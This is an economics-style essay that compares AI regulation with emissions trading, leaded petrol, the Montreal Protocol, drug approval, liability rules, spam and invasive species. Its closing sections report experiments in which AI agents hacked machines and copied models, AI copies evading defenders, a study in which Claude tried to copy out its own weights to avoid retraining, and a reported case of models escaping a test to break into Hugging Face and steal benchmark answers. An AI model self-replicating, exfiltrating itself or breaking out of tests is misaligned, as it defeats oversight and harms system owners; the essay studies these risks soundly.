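Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons, well under the final cap of 8.95 million. The permits caused only part of this fall. About a third of the reduction in the early years came from Congress's earlier deregulation of the railways, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations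 further east.

The scheme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, 15% to 90% less than the estimated cost of more rigid rules. Its benefits were worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year. More than 95% of them came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Lawmakers had been trying to protect forests and lakes, which recovered much more slowly than they expected.

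Congress had no credible estimate of the benefits when it chose the cap. It aimed roughly for the point where further reductions would become much more expensive. This suggests that a government can set a useful limit on AI without first measuring the harm, although Congress was also lucky. Without the health benefits, the scheme would probably have cost more than it was worth.

Enforcement was simple. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a company that exceeded its permits paid $2,000 per ton. Nearly every company complied.

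Trading also moved pollution to places where it did more harm. Chan, Chupp and colleagues calculate in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that in 2002 the scheme saved power companies $200 million compared with a uniform standard that allowed the same total emissions. But western plants sold permits to eastern plants, which had more people living nearby, so damage to health was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been without trading. Tradable permits for data centres' electricity use could have the same fault, because an extra megawatt strains some grids far more than others.

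The market eventually collapsed because the law did not allow the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to lower the cap as evidence about health improved. The agency tried to lower it through a separate regulation, but a court struck that regulation down in 2008, and its replacement sharply restricted trading between states. The price of a permit fell from more than $1,200 in 2005 to 56 cents in 2012.

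Emissions continued to fall for other reasons. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* puts the total reduction at over 95% and attributes it to the permits, later rules and changes in the energy sector. In 2025, coal plants' emissions rose by 18% to 705,000 tons as the Trump administration promoted coal, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. The original cap could not prevent this because it was more than twelve times the plants' emissions. A fixed cap on compute would become outdated even sooner as algorithms improved, so a regulator would need the legal power to change it.

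### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which lets engines run at higher compression without knocking. Lead harms children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure. The United States first aimed to reduce the lead in petrol, and later to remove almost all of it.

*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes two policies that worked together. From the 1975 model year, cars with catalytic converters had to use unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the converters. The EPA also limited how much lead refiners could use, cutting the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams by 1986. Refiners could trade lead permits from late 1982 and, from 1985, save them for later use.

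Lead use would have fallen anyway as people scrapped their old cars. The limits on refiners accounted for about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. Without them, US lead use would not have fallen to its 1981 level until about 1987.

The EPA expected the strictest limit on lead in gasoline to cost about $600 million in 1986, compared with more than $5 billion a year in benefits from lower blood pressure alone. Letting refiners trade and save permits reduced the cost by hundreds of millions of dollars. Refiners replaced about a third of the lost octane with other additives and most of the rest by changing the refining process.

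The EPA could check refiners' reports against the sales of lead additive makers. But because the limit applied to the average amount of lead per gallon, anyone who diluted leaded petrol could earn permits. Service stations began mixing alcohol into it and selling the permits they gained. The agency had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but soon had to handle error-filled reports from another 600 blenders. Some may have sold invalid permits and disappeared before anyone noticed. Bornstein and Bedi's proposal for AI has a similar weakness, because a company might earn extra permits by running cheap, pointless calculations.

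Trading became less useful as the goal approached zero. From 1988 every refinery had to meet the same limit, and the United States banned lead in petrol in 1996, when refiners had already removed almost all of it. Other countries took longer, and Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

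### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then lowered the cap almost to zero as evidence of the damage grew and replacements improved. Rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The world has now phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

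Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated in 2009 what would have happened if production had instead kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That comparison probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, since some countries had already restricted spray cans and others would surely have acted as the damage became obvious. The difference is still large, as scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

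The treaty was affordable because industry found replacements. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed strict controls for years but changed its position in the late 1980s, when it could expect to sell the alternatives. Rich countries have also given more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch. But many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those too.

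Governments measured the production, import and export of CFCs, which was manageable because only a few companies made them. The United States enforced its share of the cap with tradable permits and added a tax in 1990.

Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. A secret AI training run leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to find the chips it runs on.

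### Drug approval

Drug approval is a clear example of a licence preventing a disaster. Around 1960, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, including to pregnant women. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, several thousand of them in West Germany. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug, and the country had only 17 known cases.

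In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this reduced the number of new drugs by more than half, and found little sign that the remaining ones were better. But other countries were also producing fewer new drugs. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, compared with about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. Regulation therefore seems to explain part of the American decline.

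A later change in the law gives better evidence about the harm done by delay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers, and the agency has agreed to meet deadlines. Approvals became much faster. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so rushing tired or cautious reviewers can do harm. Fees that paid for more staff would probably help the EU's small unit for evaluating AI models.

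A licence can also fail to keep a harmful product off the market. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its early trials were too small and short to settle whether it increased the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial confirmed that it did. David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

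The FDA relies on trials in which researchers randomly choose who receives a drug. This works because a drug's effects do not depend on whether anyone is testing it. An AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. The maker of a dangerous drug can also stop selling it, and the remaining pills are eventually used up or expire, whereas people can keep copying a published AI model indefinitely. Both differences strengthen the case for caution before release, but the first also makes it harder for a regulator to know how the system it approves will behave.

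### Oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It made shipowners strictly liable for spills and raised the usual limit on a tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's size. Owners had to prove they could pay up to the limit. The act also created a clean-up fund, paid for by a tax on oil, and required tankers to have double hulls by 2015.

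No tanker spill in US waters since then has come close to the size of the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. But tankers became safer worldwide. The global average fell from about nine spills above 700 tonnes a year in the 1980s to about eight in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The improvement began before the act, since spills had been far more common in the 1970s. The act may still explain part of the later decline, because it encouraged other countries to require double hulls.

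The effect of liability is hard to separate from that of safer ships. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. A simple design rule therefore accounted for much of the improvement. Liability may also have made captains and owners more careful, but the trend in spills cannot show by how much.

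The limits on liability were also low compared with the cost of a major disaster. For a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, the new limit came to about $114 million, while Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. The limit does not protect an owner that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010, the act capped damages other than clean-up costs at $75 million. BP gave up this protection and eventually paid more than $60 billion, which would have bankrupted a smaller company.

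Better evidence for liability comes from oil and gas wells on land. In 2019 Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required producers to post a bond or otherwise guarantee they could pay for environmental damage. Many of the smallest producers closed, larger firms with better records took over much of their production, and the small firms that remained did less damage. This supports compulsory insurance for AI start-ups, but also suggests that some would have to close.

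### Nuclear accidents

When the United States began building nuclear power stations, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not risk more themselves. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore limited liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million.

The industry has since taken over the government's share. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, no matter who was at fault. Altogether, this would provide about $16 billion. So each operator has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, as Trout hopes AI developers would have in a mutual insurer.

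Nobody knows how much this arrangement has improved safety, because nuclear operators also need federal licences and have government inspectors on site, and serious accidents are too rare for a useful comparison. After the worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs.

The limit on nuclear operators' liability amounts to a subsidy, because they do not pay to insure against harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth $22 million a year per reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation to $2.3 million. Such estimates depend on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened, so a government would find it at least as hard to value a similar limit for AI developers.

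Removing the liability limit would not guarantee that victims could recover their losses from the operator. Japan had no limit at the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but the operator, TEPCO, could not pay, and the government took control of the company. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at about $190 billion, nearly twelve times what the US pool could provide. Pooled insurance is useful for a moderately serious accident, but in a catastrophe taxpayers and victims bear most of the cost with or without a legal limit.

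### Single policies and combinations

A car standard and tradable permits together reduced leaded petrol, and the Oil Pollution Act combined liability with a tax and a design rule. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically whether such combinations work better than single policies.

Researchers first looked for sudden falls in emissions, then for policies that might explain them. They examined buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries, where governments had adopted or tightened about 1,500 climate policies between 1998 and 2022. They found 69 large falls, averaging 19%. In 63 cases, a government had adopted or tightened at least one policy within two years of the fall.

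About 70% of the matched falls in emissions followed two or more policies. Most instruments had larger effects in combination. For example, bans on fossil-fuel heating and similar equipment were associated with a 32% fall in emissions from buildings when other policies accompanied them, but only 13% on their own. The exception was taxation, which in this study includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and tradable permits. It worked about as well alone as in combination, or better.

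Taxation worked best where companies made most of the decisions. In industry in rich countries, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes. Households respond less reliably to prices, so reducing emissions from homes and cars more often took a mixture of policies. In developing countries, pricing produced none of the large falls in emissions from electricity. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), a summary of the study, attributes this partly to prices that were too low. Stechemesser and colleagues also mention that a carbon price changes little in electricity markets where governments control prices.

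The study is weaker evidence for combining policies than it first appears. Each sector in each country had an average of about nine policy changes over 25 years, or about one every three years. A window of two years on either side of a fall would therefore often contain a policy by chance, and sometimes several. Stechemesser and colleagues accept that one policy in a combination may cause most of the fall. Their method also misses small effects and does not compare costs. The study still suggests that a ban or subsidy usually has to be combined with other policies to work, and that a sufficiently high price can work alone on profit-seeking firms.

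### What the successful policies had in common

The three clearest successes were against sulphur dioxide, lead and CFCs. In each case, regulators could identify the main sources and measure what they produced, and substitutes would let people keep most of the benefits. The table shows how far AI meets these conditions.

| | Few sources | Measurable output | Available substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
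| Sulphur dioxide | About 3,200 generating units | Yes, with chimney monitors | Low-sulphur coal and filters |
| Leaded petrol | About 250 refineries, before the blenders joined | Yes, from sales of lead and petrol | Other additives and refining methods |
| CFCs | A small number of chemical companies | Yes, from production and trade | New chemicals |
| Data centres' electricity use | Yes, for large sites | Yes, with meters | Cleaner power and more efficient chips |
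| Training of leading AI models | Yes, a handful of companies | Computation, but not danger | Only in part |
| Use of open-weight models | No | Rarely | Only in part |

Large data centres meet all three conditions for their effects on the grid and the climate. There may be many of them, but that need not be a problem if they are metered. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) lists 3,236 generating units at 1,135 power stations under the sulphur dioxide rules in 2023. A tax or cap on data centres' electricity or emissions could use much the same methods.

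The companies that train the leading models meet the first condition, but exempting smaller firms could make that less true. In the 1970s, US oil rules favoured small refineries, and the total number of refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. It fell back within two years of the special treatment ending. Exempting small AI developers might likewise encourage investors to create more of them.

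Measurement is a bigger problem, because the size of a training run is only a rough guide to danger. A ton of sulphur dioxide also does more harm in some places than in others, but scientists can estimate the difference. AI regulators would have to rely on tests of each system, so the record of drug approval is more relevant than that of pollution permits.

Some uses of AI have substitutes. A company that needs to sort invoices can often use a small, specialised model instead of the most capable one. But a developer competing to build the most capable system has nothing equally profitable to switch to. The closest equivalent to DuPont's CFC replacements would be an equally capable system that was reliably safe, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Until someone does, strict limits on the most capable systems will cost their developers more, and meet more resistance, than the limits on lead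 or CFCs did.

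## Lessons from harms that spread by themselves

Weeds and computer viruses can multiply, unlike sulphur dioxide, so the harm from releasing one depends mostly on what happens afterwards. Companies and governments have decades of experience with two such harms, invasive species and junk email, which criminals often send from computers that viruses have taken over.

### The reproduction number

Suppose each copy of a harmful program leads on average to R further copies before someone removes it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent quantity for diseases the reproduction number. One release leads on average to R copies in the first generation, R² in the second, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

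Suppose also that each copy makes a new one every ten days on average and does $1,000 of harm in total. R is then the number of days a copy lasts before removal, divided by ten.

| Days before removal | R | Expected copies from one release | Expected harm from one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | $2,000 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 11 | 1.1 | No finite number | No finite amount |

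The last column is also the Pigouvian tax on a release. The right tax therefore depends on how quickly other people find and remove the copies, which the person who releases the program may not control. A small error in estimating R can also change the tax a lot. A regulator who thought R was 0.9 when it was 0.99 would charge a tenth of the right amount.

Faster removal can achieve as much as a heavy tax. If there are 100 releases and defenders take nine days to remove each copy, the expected total is 1,000 copies. A tax that halved the number of releases would reduce this to 500. Removing each copy one day sooner would have the same effect, because R would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and each release would lead to five copies instead of ten.

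When R is above 1, the copies keep multiplying until they run out of machines or defenders improve. If many copies are already spreading at R = 1.1, halving their number delays the same outcome by only about seven generations. Getting R below 1 then matters far more than choosing the right price.

Preventing releases can still help while releases are rare, because some die out by chance. If each copy lasts exactly 11 days and makes new copies at random times, a single release has about an 18% chance of taking off. With five releases, the chance that at least one takes off is 62%, and with 20 it is 98%.

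This creates a problem for a tax equal to the harm that one more release does. If an invasion would cost $1 billion, the first release adds about $176 million of expected harm, but the twentieth adds only about $4 million, because an invasion is almost certain by then. A government that based its tax on the twentieth release would charge very little for releases that are disastrous together. It might do better to prevent nearly all releases or, if that is impossible, to spend money on limiting the damage.

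### Why charging for email failed

The viruses that recruit computers to send spam copy themselves, though the spam messages do not. Spam would be an extreme externality even without this copying. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the harm would be greater if companies did not spend so much on filters. A tax equal to the harm would end almost all spam, but it would be hard to collect.

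*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email, instead of charging the sender money. In a later version called hashcash, the computer tries different numbers, combining each with the recipient's address and the time, until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one calculation. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone who sent 20 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer could send at most 8,640 a day from each computer.

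Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. At that price, a spammer would need to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to prevent this.

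Advertisers could afford that price. About 0.003% of recipients bought something, so a sale would take about 33,000 messages and cost $33 in advertising, while some sellers of fake medicines made more than $57 on each order.

The scheme looked worse once Laurie and Clayton considered spammers who use other people's computers. Security companies estimated that a virus called MyDoom had infected between 500,000 and a million machines earlier that year. With a million hijacked machines, spammers could solve many puzzles without paying for the computing. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day.

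Honest users would then suffer too. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some sent far more. Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the limit would have blocked some email from 1.6% of them if applied daily, and from 13% if applied hourly. The website CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

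Any requirement that people can meet with stolen resources has the same weakness. A possible improvement is to give unfamiliar senders harder puzzles and established senders with good records easier ones. CircleID describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to do this, based on the finding that a computer sending email for the first time is at least 95% likely to be sending spam. This would spare many honest users, but most of the benefit would come from judging the sender, as a licensing authority does. A spammer could also still hijack a computer with a good record.

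### Going after the banks

Spammers could steal computing power, but they still needed a way to collect customers' money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam from the message to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised, which sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

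Those banks were also much harder to replace than anything else the spammers used. A new web address could cost less than $1, and 1,000 hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200, depending on where they were. Opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and few banks wanted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to send card payments to the banks that served spammers.

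Trademark owners soon tried a similar approach. They bought counterfeit goods to identify the account that received the money, then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the seller's bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the effect of these complaints by making their own purchases over two years. In nearly every case, the account stopped operating within 30 days of a complaint.

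Sellers usually stayed in business after losing an account. After a complaint, 69% of the sellers' next payments went through a different bank. Only 21% of accounts had no successful purchase afterwards, barely more than the 18% for accounts that disappeared without a complaint. But switching banks was expensive. Banks typically held back about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for several months to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million.

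The campaign against pirated software was much more successful than the one against online pharmacies. Complainants pursued all the main software sales networks and each new account they opened, until banks had no reason to accept them. One participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all such networks had closed. Online pharmacies were more numerous and profitable, and they faced less consistent pressure. Some began telephoning new customers or demanding identity documents to keep out test buyers. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

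Sellers later found better ways to evade the pressure. McCoy (2016) describes firms that specialised in processing card payments for counterfeiters and were designed to survive complaints. Two years later, merchants were still changing their methods whenever researchers traced them, according to Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. Acting against a scarce resource can therefore do far more than putting a price on a plentiful one, but defenders have to sustain the action and apply it to every seller.

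### Taxing imported plants

Plant importers are easier to tax than spammers because they have business addresses and usually want to obey the law. Some garden plants escape and take over wetlands or farmland, and ending their sale does not remove those already growing wild. Knowler and Barbier (2005), in *Importing exotic plants and the risk of invasion*, asked whether market-based policies could deal with this risk and argued that a tax might balance the damage from invasions against the benefits of new plants.

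A related paper, *Commercialization decisions and the economics of introduction*, explains how such a tax would work, using the example of purple loosestrife, a European garden flower that has spread through North American wetlands. Nurseries keep entering the market for a new plant until one more would make no profit. Each extra nursery makes the plant more likely to escape and increases the damage per hectare if it does, so an "introducers' pay" tax should equal the expected cost of both effects.

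Suppose the most profitable nursery would earn $99,000 a year, the next $98,000, and so on down to zero, so without a tax there would be 100 nurseries. Each one adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an invasion that would cost $40 million. The right tax equals the expected damage from each nursery, $40,000 a year, and leaves 60 nurseries. If a good eradication team could limit the damage to $4 million, the tax would be only $4,000 and 96 nurseries would remain. If nobody could stop the spread and the damage was $400 million, the tax would be $400,000, which is more than any nursery earns and would amount to a ban.

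A tax is therefore reasonable when the authorities know how likely a species is to spread and can contain an escape. But they often have to decide before anyone has grown the plant in the country, and a flat tax on nurseries charges the same for harmless plants as for dangerous ones. Screening each species and refusing the most dangerous is more precise. Australia has done this since 1997, using 49 questions about a plant's biology and its record elsewhere.

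A tax can still pay for other protection. *The North American horticultural industry and the risk of plant invasion* (Barbier, Gwatipedza and colleagues) finds that the right annual fee would be high if exotic plants made up a large share of nurseries' profits, and would discourage the industry from expanding. *Implementing Policies to Control Invasive Plant Species* (Barbier, Knowler and colleagues, 2013) suggests spending the revenue from a yearly licence fee on research, screening, education and the eradication of past invasions. *Paying for Protection from Invasive Species*, in Issues in Science and Technology, approvingly quotes a similar proposal by the marine biologist Jim Carlton for industries that transport invasive species.

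### Inspections and ballast water

Many invasive species arrive by accident, as insects on imported plants or as larvae in the water that ships carry for balance. Inspectors can't examine everything, and Lichtenberg and Olson (2011) note in *Tariffs and the Risk of Invasive Pest Introductions* that inspection may not be worthwhile for shipments with very low or very high infestation rates. Inspectors find very little when almost every shipment is clean, and when almost every shipment is infested, it is cheaper to treat or refuse them all without inspection.

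In 2012 Andrew Liebhold and colleagues compared routine US plant inspections with more thorough checks of randomly chosen shipments, and estimated that the routine inspections missed roughly 70% of infested shipments. Protection against invasive species also depends on the least careful participant, because one careless port can let in a species that every other port has kept out. Perrings (2001), in *The economics of biological invasions*, therefore calls it a "weakest link" public good.

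Rules on ballast water have worked better in the North American Great Lakes. Zebra mussels, which clog water pipes, arrived there from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s. From 1993 the United States required ships from overseas to replace their ballast with ocean water, which kills many freshwater species. But ships that reported empty tanks were exempt, even though the tanks still held some water and mud. Canada began requiring these ships to flush their tanks with salt water in 2006, and the United States did the same in 2008.

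Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac found in 2022 that the rate at which new invaders were discovered had since fallen by 85%, to its lowest in two centuries. Part of the fall could have another cause, such as that the most likely invaders had already arrived. The rules were also unusually easy to enforce, because ocean-going ships enter the lakes through a single seaway where inspectors can check all of them. The rules did not stop small boats from carrying the zebra mussels already there to other lakes and rivers.

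An international treaty that came into force in 2017 extends ballast-water controls to ships worldwide. It sets a fixed limit on the number of living organisms in the water they discharge. Most ships meet this limit with onboard treatment equipment.

### Removing an outbreak while it is small

Once a species arrives, speed matters more than price. Suppose a population grows by 10% a day and a team can remove 50 individuals a day. If the team starts when there are 400, it removes more than the 40 added each day, and the population shrinks. If it starts when there are 600, the population adds 60 a day and keeps growing.

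Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn found a similar pattern in 2002 in attempts to eradicate weeds in California. Professionals usually succeeded against infestations smaller than a hectare. They eliminated about a third of those between one and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Eradicating anything larger was very unlikely with realistic resources.

The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* shows how much a quick response can matter. A patch of about one square metre appeared off Monaco in 1984, and nobody removed it. By 2000 the seaweed had affected roughly 130 square kilometres of seabed off six countries. When divers found it in a lagoon near San Diego that year, a team covered the patches with plastic sheets and poisoned them with chlorine. California declared it eradicated in 2006, after spending about $7 million.

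Authorities can only respond this quickly if they are already monitoring for invasive species. Resources' *Developing policies to combat invasive species* describes research into where to place limited surveillance, including traps for wood-boring insects that could threaten New Zealand's timber industry. Authorities also need the money before an outbreak, which is another reason to collect a regular fee in advance. A court award against the importer would usually come too late to pay for eradication.

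### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike mussels carried in ballast tanks, AI copies could deliberately change how they spread to evade controls. Spammers did this too, but people had to notice each new obstacle and work out a response. A capable AI system could change its own code, move to a different host or stay inactive during a search, then pass a successful method to other copies at once. R could therefore rise above 1 after defenders had measured it as safely low. Defenders can use AI to find copies faster, but it would be unwise to rely on keeping R at 0.95.

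AI is easier to control than most invasive species because it needs hardware. A mussel feeds on plankton for free, whereas each AI copy in the break-even model costs $10 a day to run. A thief who runs copies on other people's computers still needs suitable machines, and most home computers today cannot run the most capable models. In 2004, by contrast, a hijacked home computer could solve email puzzles in the background. A copy on a hijacked server is also likely to slow the owner's other work or increase the electricity bill. This protection is much weaker for small models, and it will weaken further as running costs fall.

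Chips and large cloud companies may therefore be useful bottlenecks for controlling AI, as banks were for spam. Restricting payments is less promising, because an agent that holds cryptocurrency, as Automaton's agents do, may never need a card account. With spam, trademark owners also had a reason to buy counterfeit goods and complain, whereas the customers of a self-funding AI agent might be satisfied and have no reason to complain.

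Many AI copies also make money lawfully. A company will run more copies when demand for its service grows, and that growth alone is no reason to push R below 1 for them. The imported-plant trade is a better comparison than spam, because most of what it sells is harmless and people value it. But a nursery owner can see which species a plant is, whereas two copies of the same AI model can do completely different things. A regulator who wanted to stop only the harmful copies would have to look at what each was doing and who was responsible for it.

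Finally, a biological eradication can be complete. California's divers were finished once they had killed the last piece of seaweed, unless someone brought in more. But shutting down every running copy of an AI system would still leave the stored weights, which could be used to run it again.

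## Copies of AI that nobody owns

These policies all require someone who can pay a tax, hold a permit, apply for a licence or answer a lawsuit. If an AI system copied itself onto a stolen machine without human help, the copy would have no owner to do any of these things, and the machine's owner would be one of its victims.

Even AI copies that nobody owns come from a model that somebody trained, and somebody published its weights, failed to protect them or started the first copy. Governments can regulate those people before the copying begins. The urgency depends on how well AI systems can copy themselves and whether they would do so without being told to.

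### How well AI systems can copy themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes experiments in which researchers told AI agents to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. A small open-weight model that runs on a single chip succeeded in 33%. In a separate test, this small model spread to three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each new copy starting the next.

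These rates leave out attempts in which the model refused. The targets were also easy, because the researchers built them with simple flaws and no defences, and told the agents where to find them. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied another company's open-weight model instead. The 81% therefore does not measure how well Claude could escape from Anthropic.

Outside the laboratory, a copy would first have to find a badly protected machine with powerful enough chips, and few servers on the internet have such chips. The researchers think this is probably the main obstacle. But in the laboratory, making each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 report the researchers cite. A copy that lasted ten days and made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts, so the reproduction number would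 be above 1 if more than one in 240 succeeded. Nobody has tested how much of that time a copy would spend searching.

Earlier experiments covered less of the process. In 2025 Pan and colleagues found that an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the second machine. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, measured skills such as obtaining computing power and copying weights, but never required a model to combine them. On 15 of 20 types of task, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries.

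*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on self-replication "speculative", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. It counts Pan's study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The review appeared in October 2026 but assessed only studies found by August 2025, so it does not include the much stronger results from May 2026.

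Those later results show that a system can break in and copy a model in one continuous process, but not that copies could find their own machines and evade defenders for weeks. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. A government that insists on proof of these abilities might therefore get it only from a real outbreak.

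### Harder targets and cheaper machines

Two results from late 2026 bear on whether AI copies will remain limited to easy targets and expensive chips. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated, well-defended company network without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run. The median cost for the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

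The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and a fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the result makes it less reassuring that the targets in the May experiments were easy.

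The two OpenAI models did not have to copy themselves, and OpenAI can cut off access to them. But AISI thinks open-weight models may reach similar hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

In October, Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread through cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a very large open-weight model installed a much smaller one on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but that no small model managed the whole process alone. Fifteen TV boxes working together produced only 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes.

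ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers expect such a program to need days to make each copy. The reproduction number could still exceed 1, because people rarely inspect their TV boxes and a copy could go unnoticed for a long time. If a copy survived for a year, making one new copy every six months would be enough for the number of copies to grow.

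### Whether AI systems try to copy themselves

All these experiments measure ability, because the researchers told the models to copy something. Evidence that models would do so without being told to is much weaker. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would make it comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison group. Uuk and colleagues warn that models in such artificial crises may be playing a role or following cues in the scenario.

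AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, even though the success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

In 2026, several AI agents being tested attacked real organisations. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a standard set of problems when the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

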